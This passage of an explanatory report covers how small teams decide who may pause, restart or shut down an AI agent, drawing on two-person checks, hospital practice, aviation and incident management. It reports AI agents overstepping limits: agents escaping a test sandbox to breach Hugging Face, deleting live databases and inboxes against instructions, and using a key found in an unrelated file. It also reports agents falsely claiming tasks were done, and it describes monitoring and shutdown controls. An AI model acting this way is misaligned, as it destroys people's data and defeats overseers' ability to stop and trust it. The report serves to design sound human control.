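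In a second version, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the session and absent from every target after that. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. After the marks stopped, the second inspectors found 3.1 of the remaining nine targets, about as many as people working alone. Seeing a colleague's work did not clearly harm detection here, but it did in an earlier experiment by the same group, in which people were doing several tasks at once.

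These results may differ partly because a second watcher helps most where a lone watcher misses a lot, as the image searchers did. If one person alone catches 90% of faults and having a partner cuts that by a quarter, each catches 67.5%, and two independent watchers together catch 89%, which is no better than one person alone. If one person alone catches only 40%, a pair catches 51% even after the same drop.

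The company's operators answer customers while watching the agent, so they resemble the distracted plant controllers more than the image searchers. None of the participants risked losing a job or annoying a founder, and the experimenters calculated team scores by combining the results of people who never worked together. The results still suggest that telling two operators to "both watch the agent" may achieve little unless each knows that someone will look at their individual checks.

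### What hospitals learned from double-checking medicines

Hospitals have far more experience with two-person checks, because many require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these. Nurses completed a double-check for 94% of them, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other what to expect, for example by reading out the dose.

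Compulsory double-checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with them and 71 without, including minor departures from the prescription or hospital policy. Where double-checking was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose it and 37 when they did not. Nurses may have asked for a second check when they had real doubts, which would make it more useful, but the doses they chose to double-check may also have differed in other ways.

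Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average. At the hospital's usual volume, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day.

Randomised trials give a better idea of what a check can do when people perform it properly. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses with simulated patients. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check noticed a planted dosing error, compared with 2 of the 22 assigned to single checks. Double-checking helped, but two thirds of the pairs assigned to it still missed the error.

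In a larger simulation, published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals used both methods. They detected 78% of planted errors with independent double-checks and 66% with single checks. The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, whose detection rose from 63% to 83%. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses also found more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests they relied on the second checker.

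*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier systematic review, found 13 studies of very uneven quality. Only one of the three good studies linked double-checking to fewer errors, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals adopted the practice widely without strong evidence that it worked, and a small company could easily do the same by requiring a second approver.

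### What makes a check independent

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, an operator who reads the engineer's note saying "duplicate refunds fixed" and approves it has not done a check, which would require comparing sources such as the agent's refund log and the bank statement.

The second person should also reach a conclusion before hearing the first person's. Cymek's blinded inspectors did this because the software hid their partner's marks. The company could have each reviewer list the refunds that look wrong before opening the other's list.

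Visibility matters too, since the loss of effort disappeared when monitors expected individual feedback. Standing also matters, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. An operator reviewing the engineer's repair is in much the same position as a first officer flying with an admired captain.

People check less carefully when they repeat a check often, even when the procedure is sound. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing children's wards, describes the required second checks as "performative at best". One nurse asked why the process was necessary when the dose had been right on Wednesday and had not changed since. People who work with a trusted agent will be tempted by the same argument. A company should therefore reserve two-person checks for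 a few important decisions, such as restarting after a fault, and not require them for every refund.

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

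A false match could lead guards to detain an innocent person. If either reviewer doubts the match, no one acts on it. The Act does not require two people to press the stop button described elsewhere in the same article, so it makes the system's output harder to act on without making the system harder to stop.

The word "separately" suggests independent checking, but the Act does not require the second reviewer to work without seeing the first one's answer. Two reviewers who see the same blurred photograph and the same high similarity score could easily make the same mistake. An explanatory recital allows one reviewer to be the system's operator and, to avoid needless delay, says that automatic logs of the two verifications may be enough.

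A wide exception lets EU or national law waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

### One person to pause, two to restart

A small team can use the same asymmetry for its agent by making it easy to reduce what the agent does and harder to increase it.

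The sequence begins when anyone on the team sees a possible fault and pauses the agent. They don't need anyone's agreement, but they must immediately tell the others what they saw. If the pause does not stop the damage, the same person may revoke the agent's access.

Somebody then has to find the cause. At the company, the engineer might discover that the agent repeats a refund whenever the payment service is slow to confirm the first one. The engineer fixes the bug and tests the agent on copies of the five orders that went wrong.

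Two people must then approve the restart, and at least one of them should not have built or repaired the agent. An operator could check the test results against the payment records while the engineer reviews the code. The person who paused the agent should be able to present evidence, but their approval should not be required, because that would let one worried colleague keep the agent off indefinitely.

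Widening the agent's permissions requires two people for the same reason, even if the agent never stopped running. Raising its refund limit from €50 to €500 makes each mistake up to ten times as expensive. Anyone may lower the limit alone.

| Action | People needed | If a second person does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent or narrow its permissions | One | It happens anyway |
| Restart the agent after a pause | Two | The agent stays paused |
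| Widen the agent's permissions | Two | The old limits remain |
| Shut the agent down when a pause has worked | Two | The agent stays paused |
| Shut the agent down when a pause has failed | One | It happens anyway |

Suppose each approver would wrongly pass an unrepaired agent one time in five. Two approvers who judge independently would both make that mistake one time in 25. If the second simply trusts the first, the error rate stays at one in five.

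It also helps to settle the conditions for restarting before anyone is under pressure to resume. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) does this for lightning, so crews don't have to argue about whether the sky looks clear. Crews outside a protected building must stop work on nuclear weapons when lightning comes within 10 miles (16 km). They may resume when the storm is beyond that distance or the sensors show that the danger has passed. If the warning system cannot show either, they wait until 30 minutes after the last lightning within 5 miles.

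AI rules offer little comparable guidance. Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained when a stopped system may resume.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from aviation of a restart that depended on correcting a fault. On 29 October 2018, a MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push its nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

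China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day without waiting for the FAA, and others quickly followed. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, at first said it was airworthy, then grounded it on 13 March. Each regulator could stop flights in its own airspace even though the agency that knew the aircraft best still disagreed.

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but before an aircraft could return to service, its airline had to install new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. The new software compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator. For newly built aircraft, the FAA kept the final airworthiness inspection for itself instead of delegating it to Boeing.

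The FAA's approval did not bind other countries. Europe's regulator reviewed the aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

A small team can learn the most from what happened after the first crash. Telling pilots how to cope with the fault did not fix it. The company would do the same if it told operators to cancel duplicate refunds by hand and left the agent running. The comparison has limits, since hundreds of lives depended on the aircraft and regulators had large staffs to examine it. A refund agent does not need a 20-month review, but the company can still ask for a known cause, a tested repair and approval from someone other than the builder.

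### Objections to the arrangement

**A pause can do harm.** If an agent is halfway through a task, the software version of a glide stop lets it reach a safe point first. An agent that screens orders for fraud gives no protection while it is off, so it needs a fallback, such as holding large orders until a person has looked at them. If every pause is dangerous and no fallback exists, the refinery's rule is safer, with one qualified person on duty who can order the stop. Requiring a second approver would still only add delay.

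**The second person may be absent.** Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available among the reasons for skipped checks. The second person can also be present but useless as a check. In 2013, missile officers twice broke safety rules by leaving the blast door of their control centre open while one of the two slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*.

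Under the asymmetric arrangement, an absence can delay a restart but never a pause. The company can shorten the delay by accepting any two suitable people instead of two named ones, just as the directory requires any three of its seven key holders. The engineer and an operator could then approve a restart on the Tuesday when the founder is flying and the finance manager is off. If only one person is available, they could let the agent answer messages with refunds turned off, if the team has agreed in advance that this is safe.

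**A reluctant team may leave a useful system off.** The person who approves a restart will get the blame if it goes wrong, while the harm from keeping the agent off is spread across slow replies and tired operators. Requiring two approvers makes this worse. If each independently rejects a properly repaired agent one time in ten, the agent will stay off 19% of the time.

The company can counter this by setting a deadline for the review, say the end of the next working day, and requiring anyone who refuses a restart to name the condition the agent has not met. Someone should also report what the pause is costing. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the whole team should decide. The agent should not restart automatically, because people could then get it running again by failing to review it. A staged restart also makes approval easier, because the approvers accept a small risk instead of vouching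 for the whole system at once. They could begin with refunds under €20 and have an operator check the first 50.

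## How small teams that use AI agents assign the authority

A rule that any one person can pause the agent but two are needed to restart it helps only if somebody is awake to notice a fault. Software companies have for decades had routines for handling services that fail at night. These routines seldom rely on the founder, and they are the closest thing a small team has to an established practice for stopping an AI agent.

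### On-call duty and the incident commander

An engineer who is "on call" has to respond at any hour when monitoring software raises an alarm. GitLab (2018), which makes tools for software developers, described how eight engineers in three time zones took weekly turns. The shifts were matched to daytime in each zone, so an alarm usually reached someone during their working day. The person on duty also handled every other infrastructure problem so that the rest of the team could keep working.

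Under *Incident Management*, part of GitLab's current public handbook, an alarm that the on-call engineer doesn't answer goes to an incident manager. If the manager cannot respond within 15 minutes, it goes to infrastructure leadership.

The five-person company works in one time zone, so someone has to be on duty at night. If the founder, the engineer and the two operators took weekly turns, each would be on duty for 13 weeks a year. For half the year, the person on duty would be an operator, who neither runs the company nor built the agent. If only the engineer knew how to respond, the engineer would be on duty all year. The engineer also built the agent, and so has reasons to doubt that it is at fault. The founder is a poor permanent choice too, because founders travel and spend their days with customers and investors.

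When a larger failure brings in several people at once, they need a coordinator. For this, Google adapted a system that firefighters created in 1968 to manage wildfires. According to *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running reliable services, the person who declares an incident usually becomes its "incident commander". The commander coordinates the work and holds every role that nobody else has taken. As colleagues arrive, the commander assigns one to make the repair and another to keep everyone informed.

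Incident command is temporary and can change hands partway through. At 6:41 one Thursday morning, a Google engineer in London got an alarm because customers could not create new server clusters, and he or she declared an incident at 7:06. Two hours later a dozen people were in the chat channel, several had been investigating without coordinating, and nobody knew the cause. The engineer handed command to a colleague in Seattle who was more experienced at running incidents, then took charge of the technical work. The handover was explicit, unlike the one on Deepwater Horizon, where the captain asked permission from a manager who was no longer in charge.

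GitLab allows only one owner per incident at a time, and only the owner may declare the incident over. According to GitLab's *Incident Manager On Call onboarding*, incident managers come from across the engineering department so that the duty does not wear out a few people. An engineer can therefore command an incident without having any direct reports.

Teams appoint one commander because well-meaning helpers can make a failure worse. In an example from Google's *Managing Incidents*, an engineer called Malcolm changes a failing system without telling Mary, who is in charge of troubleshooting, and makes a bad outage far worse.

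The person who pauses the agent does not have to lead the response that follows. An operator could pause it in seconds and then hand the investigation to the engineer, as long as both know when the handover has happened.

### Declaring an incident

A team with a good on-call rota can still lose days if nobody declares an incident. On Monday 22 May 2017, the developer on call for Google Home, a smart speaker, noticed that a new software release made the speakers fetch voice data every 30 minutes instead of once a day. The developer stopped the release, which had reached a quarter of users. Colleagues blamed a known bug, raised the limit on server traffic and resumed the release.

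They had identified the wrong bug. The release reached every speaker on Saturday 3 June, when few developers were available, and users lost half of their requests that weekend. Complaints accumulated until Sunday afternoon, when a manager raised the traffic limit again. Nobody declared an incident during those two weeks.

The developer on duty had the authority to stop the release and promptly did so. The mistake was restarting it. Google's own review concluded that the team should have held the release back until it knew the cause. The reviewers also thought that declaring an incident would have cleared up a misunderstanding between two groups of developers. They cite Google's experience that managed incidents end sooner, but give no figures.

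GitLab tries to make it easy to declare an incident. Its *Incident Roles* describes low-severity incidents as "cheap" and notes that "no alerts" is not the same as "no problem". If customers report trouble that the monitoring has missed, the engineer on duty should declare a minor incident and investigate. At weekends, engineers work only on the two most serious of the four grades of incident and leave the rest until Monday. However, if a minor problem keeps recurring and needs weekend work, they combine the cases into a single, more serious incident. Under a rule like this, a team could leave one duplicate refund on a Saturday night until Monday, but would have to deal with five that weekend.

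People can also misuse a process that makes incidents easy to declare. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* describes staff who declare incidents to get priority or help from other departments when there is no emergency. This is less likely in a team of five who all know one another's workload. An operator there is more likely to hold back because "declaring an incident" sounds too grand for a few odd refunds.

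Google also recommends having a blunt measure ready, such as undoing the latest release, to reduce harm before anyone understands the cause. The team whose customers could not create clusters had no such measure ready, and the outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes. For an AI agent, the obvious measure is a pause.

Google and GitLab wrote these rules for their own staff, so they show what the companies intend more reliably than what happens in practice. Both also have far more engineers than a small start-up. Much less is known about small teams that run AI agents. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analysed 698 discussion threads from two new Reddit communities. In the community for people who run their own agents with a tool called OpenClaw, about 55% of the discussion concerned human control, which members mostly understood as permissions, limits and ways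 to undo mistakes. The study did not examine who in a team may use those controls.

Proposals for assigning the authority are easier to find. Four are in circulation, and each comes from an organisation with different worries.

### One named owner

In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) argue that a kill switch works only if a named person can take the system offline, clear conditions trigger the decision, and someone is responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. They warn that when a committee shares accountability and no individual can act, the decision tends to stall when speed matters most. Speed matters because an AI system can repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern.

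They add two conditions that a small company could easily overlook. The owner needs a tested way to carry on without the system, because managers will not shut down a system they believe the business cannot run without. The owner also needs supplier contracts that allow a shutdown. A bank often buys its AI from another firm, and naming an owner achieves nothing if only the supplier can switch the system off.

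For the example company, the fallback might be a page of instructions for operators to pay refunds by hand, and a message telling customers to expect a reply within a day. Without this fallback, a founder facing a busy weekend might let the agent run until Monday.

Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals and asked where they felt least prepared. About 72% named either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators. The published figure combines the two answers, so the share who named kill switch protocols could be much smaller. The survey did not measure whether anyone at their banks could stop a system.

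The obvious weakness of having a single owner is that the owner may be absent. Duffus and May's argument is strongest against arrangements in which nobody can act, and it does not require denying everyone else the power to act. A bank could name one person to answer for the system and still let others pause it. But if a small company takes "one named owner" to mean "ask the founder", it gets the hierarchical allocation that failed on the Tuesday when the founder was on a plane.

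### A veto for every team member

The opposite proposal gives everyone who works with an agent a way to halt it. *Distributed Kill Switch*, a set of practice notes, attributes this "one-vote veto" to a talk by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. The notes date the talk to May 2026, but Gartner's announcement, *Scaling Agentic AI* (2026), lists a live session on 9 April with the analysts Rémi Gulzar and Brandon Germer. The announcement does not mention a veto.

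In the version in the notes, a halt takes effect immediately, and the person who ordered it can explain afterwards. The system records who stopped what, and the team reviews each halt, by default without punishing anyone. The main argument is that agents work quickly and the people nearest to them often notice trouble first, so waiting for a superior wastes critical time. Concentrating the power in one person also creates a single point of failure. According to *Scaling Agentic AI*, a longer set of notes from an automatic transcript, Gulzar warned that if the chief information officer is standing alone with the kill switch, governance has already broken down.

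The talk's example was Luyan, a Chinese maker of automotive electronics, which reportedly lets any employee stop a project or an agent's workflow. The speaker credited the policy with large improvements in business results. This is encouraging, but it is an anecdote about one company, and according to the notes, nobody has independently confirmed it. The notes also don't include how often employees stopped work or how many of those stops were mistaken.

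The notes also list problems with the idea. People given the power without training may halt the agent constantly, or may not realise they can halt it. If every halt sets off a full emergency response, the company will soon find the practice intolerable. A halt may come too late if a second agent has already acted on the first one's output.

### Graded authority

A team can also give fewer people the authority to make more disruptive stops. *Distributed Kill Switch* recommends this, despite its title. Under its proposal, many people may cancel a single action or stop one run of the agent, fewer may pause a whole workflow across the company, and only a senior council may end an entire AI project.

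GitLab's incident rules tie an engineer's authority to how much the response would block. In a serious incident affecting users widely, the on-call engineer may block a user's account to contain it "without requiring further permission". The engineer must leave a note explaining why and linking to the incident, and somebody follows up with the user afterwards. If the response would block a whole part of the website, GitLab advises bringing in an incident manager.

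Graded authority lets a junior person act quickly without making a decision for the whole business. It suits the example company, where switching off refunds costs far less than a full shutdown. It also protects the operator, who can point to a rule that covers exactly what they did.

Somebody has to judge how severe a fault is, often before the facts are clear. An operator who sees two double refunds may think the problem is small and wait, while the same fault is also corrupting customer records. The company can reduce this risk by grading the shutdown action instead of the fault. Anyone may then switch off refunds without first having to agree on the fault's cause or severity.

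### Automatic stopping

Software can stop an agent without waiting for anyone. TechTarget, a technology publication, describes "circuit breakers" that halt an agent when it passes a set limit, such as a cap on spending or on how often it calls a service. In one of its examples, a customer support agent pays refunds outside the company's policy, and a kill switch might disable the agent, withdraw its tools and freeze its open sessions.

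OpenAI adopted automatic stopping as a goal after AI agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were passing messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed.

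The response to the final alarm was also slow. OpenAI's technical report records a security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own server clusters. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the company's failure to add monitoring after the earlier signs "nothing short of negligence".

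OpenAI now runs a mixed process for its research models, which it set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

1. Detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine its actions and reasoning.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity coming to light. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
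3. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Doubt therefore leads to a pause, much as Toyota's line stops unless the team leader cancels the worker's call. On these targets, an agent might still run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, notes that the 30 minutes is for checking the alert, and that OpenAI has published no figure for how long a stop takes from start to finish. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

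The process still depends on people responding to alerts. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time, and says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which matter because if an alarm reaches three teams at once, each could wait for the others to act.

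News reports in September linked the goal of autonomous shutdown to a letter that OpenAI sent to members of Congress. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who had demanded information about the break-in, dates the letter to 31 August. OpenAI told lawmakers in the letter that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI had already published the 30-minute rule on 18 August and the shutdown goal on 26 August. Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because it did not include the logs of the incident. He also complained that OpenAI let the tests continue after its own security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July.

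An automatic stop works at any hour, and fear of the founder can't delay it. However, it responds only to what its designers thought to measure, and it can halt an agent that is working properly. OpenAI offers customers who build agents on its models a monitor that can stop a conversation automatically. OpenAI warns in its developer guidance that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

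### Saturday, 11 p.m.

Goryachev reports that security leaders often ask who may turn off a misbehaving agent at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, and how long that would take. Suppose the example company's agent develops its refund fault that evening. From 9:10 p.m. it pays a duplicate refund of €50 every ten minutes, unnoticed. At 11:00 p.m. an operator glances at the support mailbox and finds a customer asking why the money arrived twice. The founder has gone to bed with the phone silenced and won't see messages until 7:00 a.m. The engineer is out but answers calls.

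The table assumes that each arrangement works as written and that a pause takes effect at once. The automatic rules count duplicates and respond to the third, at 9:30.

| Arrangement | Refunds stop at | Duplicates paid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder alone decides, with no deputy | 7:00 a.m. | 60 | €3,000 |
| Founder decides, and the engineer takes over after 15 minutes | 11:15 p.m. | 13 | €650 |
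| Every member may halt the agent | 11:00 p.m. | 12 | €600 |
| Graded authority, with operators allowed to switch off refunds | 11:00 p.m. | 12 | €600 |
| Automatic alert, with a pause after 30 minutes unless someone clears it | 10:00 p.m. | 6 | €300 |
| Automatic pause | 9:30 p.m. | 3 | €150 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate where the delays occur. Adding a deputy saves €2,350, the largest difference in the table, and requires adding one sentence to a company document. Once there is a deputy, the choice between the human arrangements makes little difference. The two hours before anyone looked at the mailbox cost €600 under all of them.

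A veto for everyone and graded authority produce the same loss here because both allow the person who noticed to act. If the finance manager had noticed the missing money first, a veto for everyone would have let them pause the agent immediately. If the graded rules gave that power only to operators and the engineer, the finance manager would have had to reach one of them. But a finance manager who rarely uses the agent might halt everything, including replies to customers, when switching off refunds would have been enough.

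The automatic pause looks best partly because the table assumes a fault it can detect. A counter of duplicate refunds would miss a single €5,000 refund for a €50 return. Legitimate refunds could also trigger it. A customer who orders two jackets and returns them in separate parcels should receive two refunds on one order, and three such cases in an hour might be normal in January. With the 30-minute version, the person on duty could check the three refunds and clear the alert. If nobody answered, customers would wait until morning for their money, which is a minor inconvenience.

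The company could easily combine these arrangements. The engineer would set a limit at which refunds pause and whoever is on duty gets an alert, and anyone on the team could also pause them at any time for any reason. The person on duty would run the response, and the founder would be responsible for the rota and the written rules. This resembles the role of the safety lead who helped Anthropic's teams of AI agents, in that one person is responsible for looking for problems but everyone can still act on them.

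The operator on duty must also receive safety alerts. For agents that run in a ChatGPT or Codex workspace, only the workspace's owner, not an administrator, can set up the delivery of OpenAI's safety alerts. If the founder owns the workspace, the founder has to arrange for the alerts to reach whoever is on the rota.

Goryachev suggests testing the whole process from an alert to a stopped agent and recording how many minutes it takes. The example company could do this with a fake fault one Saturday evening. It might find problems that written rules wouldn't reveal, such as that the operator's login has expired or that the engineer's phone blocks unknown numbers.

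### Hierarchy in small teams

Researchers have compared hierarchical and flatter teams for decades, though seldom in emergencies. The broadest evidence is Lindred Greer and colleagues' meta-analysis of 54 studies covering 13,914 teams, *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (2018). More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less able or willing to keep working together (−0.11). Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conflict.

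A correlation of −0.08 means that hierarchy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance, so knowing that a team has a strong boss tells you almost nothing about how well it will do. Hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different skills, whose membership changed often, or whose hierarchy was open to challenge. It did better when the task was ambiguous. The example company's members have very different skills, which counts against a strict hierarchy, but a strange fault late at night is an ambiguous task, which counts in favour of one. The studies measured general performance, and a structure that suits ordinary work might do badly when someone has ten minutes to stop a machine.

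In *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), Saerom Lee studied a large sample of video game start-ups. Flatter companies did better creatively, while those with a few levels of managers did better commercially. Lee argues that a founder who directs everyone personally becomes overwhelmed, and that employees without direction drift into power struggles and aimless exploration.

That explanation fits the founder who must approve every pause. The founder of a flat company can be a bottleneck because there is nobody in between to decide. But the study compared game companies' creative and commercial results, which are very different from missed and false stops. Companies also choose their own structure, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. A team of five has little room for extra levels, but it can get the benefit by giving someone on the rota real authority for the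 week.

Hospital trauma teams are a closer comparison, because they make urgent decisions with members who keep changing. For *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Katherine Klein and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at a trauma centre where senior surgeons worked with more junior doctors. During treatment, a senior surgeon would give a junior doctor the lead and watch, take over if the patient got worse or the junior doctor struggled, and then hand the lead back. The ranks stayed fixed, and everyone knew who could take over.

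Klein and colleagues concluded that delegating authority and taking it back when needed helped medical teams perform reliably while training their less experienced members. They studied one centre through observation and interviews, so they could not compare patient outcomes under different arrangements. Surgeons are in the room with the patient and can see when to step in, but a founder who delegates the stop decision to an operator and then boards a plane cannot take it back in time. The operator must therefore have full authority over that decision while the founder is away.

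The trauma teams' example suggests that when the founder is present, the operator could run the response while the founder listens on the call. If the founder needs to take over, saying "I have this now" would make the change of command clear.

### Nurses who may not override an algorithm

Some hospitals make nurses responsible for an automated system's results but give them little power over its decisions. In 2023, National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Lisa Bannon reported in The Wall Street Journal that 24% of them said a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make a choice they believed was not in the patient's best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override it, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

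The percentages within that group rest on only about 250 nurses. The union campaigns for limits on such systems, and the survey recorded what nurses believed but did not check whether they or the algorithm was right. It also does not show how often nurses who needed permission received it. The figures still suggest that workers who disagree with a system often lack even the mildest form of control, an override.

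Bannon also described an oncology nurse in California whose patient had triggered an alert for sepsis. The nurse was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules called for a blood test. The nurse could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but would alone have been responsible for a mistake, which the nurse said could lead to disciplinary action. The nurse therefore drew the blood despite the small risk of infection.

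More freedom to override does not guarantee better judgement. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computerised prescribing and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, and people who dismiss warnings all day can easily dismiss one that matters. But overriding a safety alert lets a prescription go ahead, while overriding a refund agent usually blocks a payment. The example company can therefore allow overrides more freely than a hospital. It could let operators cancel any refund without approval and have the founder review a few cancellations each week to see whether the operators or the agent had been right.

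## Access, credentials and whether the agent accepts the stop command

Even an operator with full authority to stop the agent at 11 p.m. on a Saturday needs the access to do it. At the example company, stopping the agent takes several steps, and most of them require logins that the operator does not have.

### From the order to its effect

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the program that carries out a model's requests the harness. The harness also returns each result to the model, which then plans the next step. Ending the harness's process breaks this cycle, so it is usually the most direct way to stop an agent.

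The company's harness runs on a rented server that only the engineer can log in to. Programs the agent has started may keep running after the engineer stops the harness. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and servers for two weeks while 20 researchers tried to make them fail. In response to harmless requests, the agents readily started background processes with no condition for ending. The agents' software, OpenClaw, also woke each agent every 30 minutes by default and could start jobs at set times. If the engineer ends only the current session, a scheduled job may start another session overnight.

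An engineer also has to revoke the agent's passwords and keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to one another. Deleting one copy of a key may not be enough, because there may be others. Some services also keep sessions open after a password changes, so the engineer has to close those sessions too.

The agent may have handed parts of its work to sub-agents, which can have their own processes and keys. It may also have left work in a queue. If it scheduled an email for 8 a.m., the email provider will send it even if the agent has been shut down.

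The last step is to check what remains. The company should look at the payment service's records and the server's list of running programs, because the agent's own account is poor evidence. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

| Step | Who at the company can do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
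| End the harness's process | Engineer | Background programs, scheduled jobs, sub-agents |
| Block payments | Engineer (by revoking the key) or finance manager (by freezing the account) | Messages and database edits |
| Revoke the database and mailbox logins | Engineer | Sessions that are already open |
| Stop sub-agents | Engineer | Work they have passed to other services |
| Cancel queued refunds and emails | Operators, for refunds; engineer, for emails | Anything already paid or sent |
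| Cut off the model | Engineer, founder or the model's vendor | Instructions the harness has already received |
| Check what remains | Finance manager (bank records) and engineer (server) | Nothing, if the check is complete |

The engineer appears in every row. If the engineer is asleep, the other four can block payments, cancel refunds one at a time and cut off the model. The simplest remedy is for the engineer to write a script that performs the first four steps and put it behind a button everyone can reach, so the operators don't need the passwords. The script's login should only be able to end processes and revoke keys, and the engineer must store that login where the agent cannot read it.

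The vendor can stop serving the model to one customer or, as Anthropic did in June 2026, to everyone, but it cannot log in to the company's server, revoke the payment key or recall an email. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone could halt it.

### Instructions that did not hold

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her instant messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

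Yue had authority over the agent and was watching it, but the control that worked was in another room. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" list, where it followed her instruction to check with her. Her real inbox was too large for the agent. When a conversation outgrows what a model can process at once, the software condenses the earlier parts and can drop an instruction.

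According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, sending "/stop" ends the current run, clears the queued follow-ups and stops any sub-agents the run started. The reply includes the number of sub-agents stopped, which the user can check. Plain phrases such as "stop" or "please stop" also work, but only when sent as a standalone message. If a frightened user types "stop, you're deleting everything", the agent may therefore treat it as an ordinary message. Operators need to know the exact command in advance.

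An earlier incident also showed that an agent may not follow a written instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company. He posted on X that the agent had deleted the live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. That separation protects the live data even if the agent ignores a freeze.

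### Failures that outrun people

On 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login did not match. It searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting firm.

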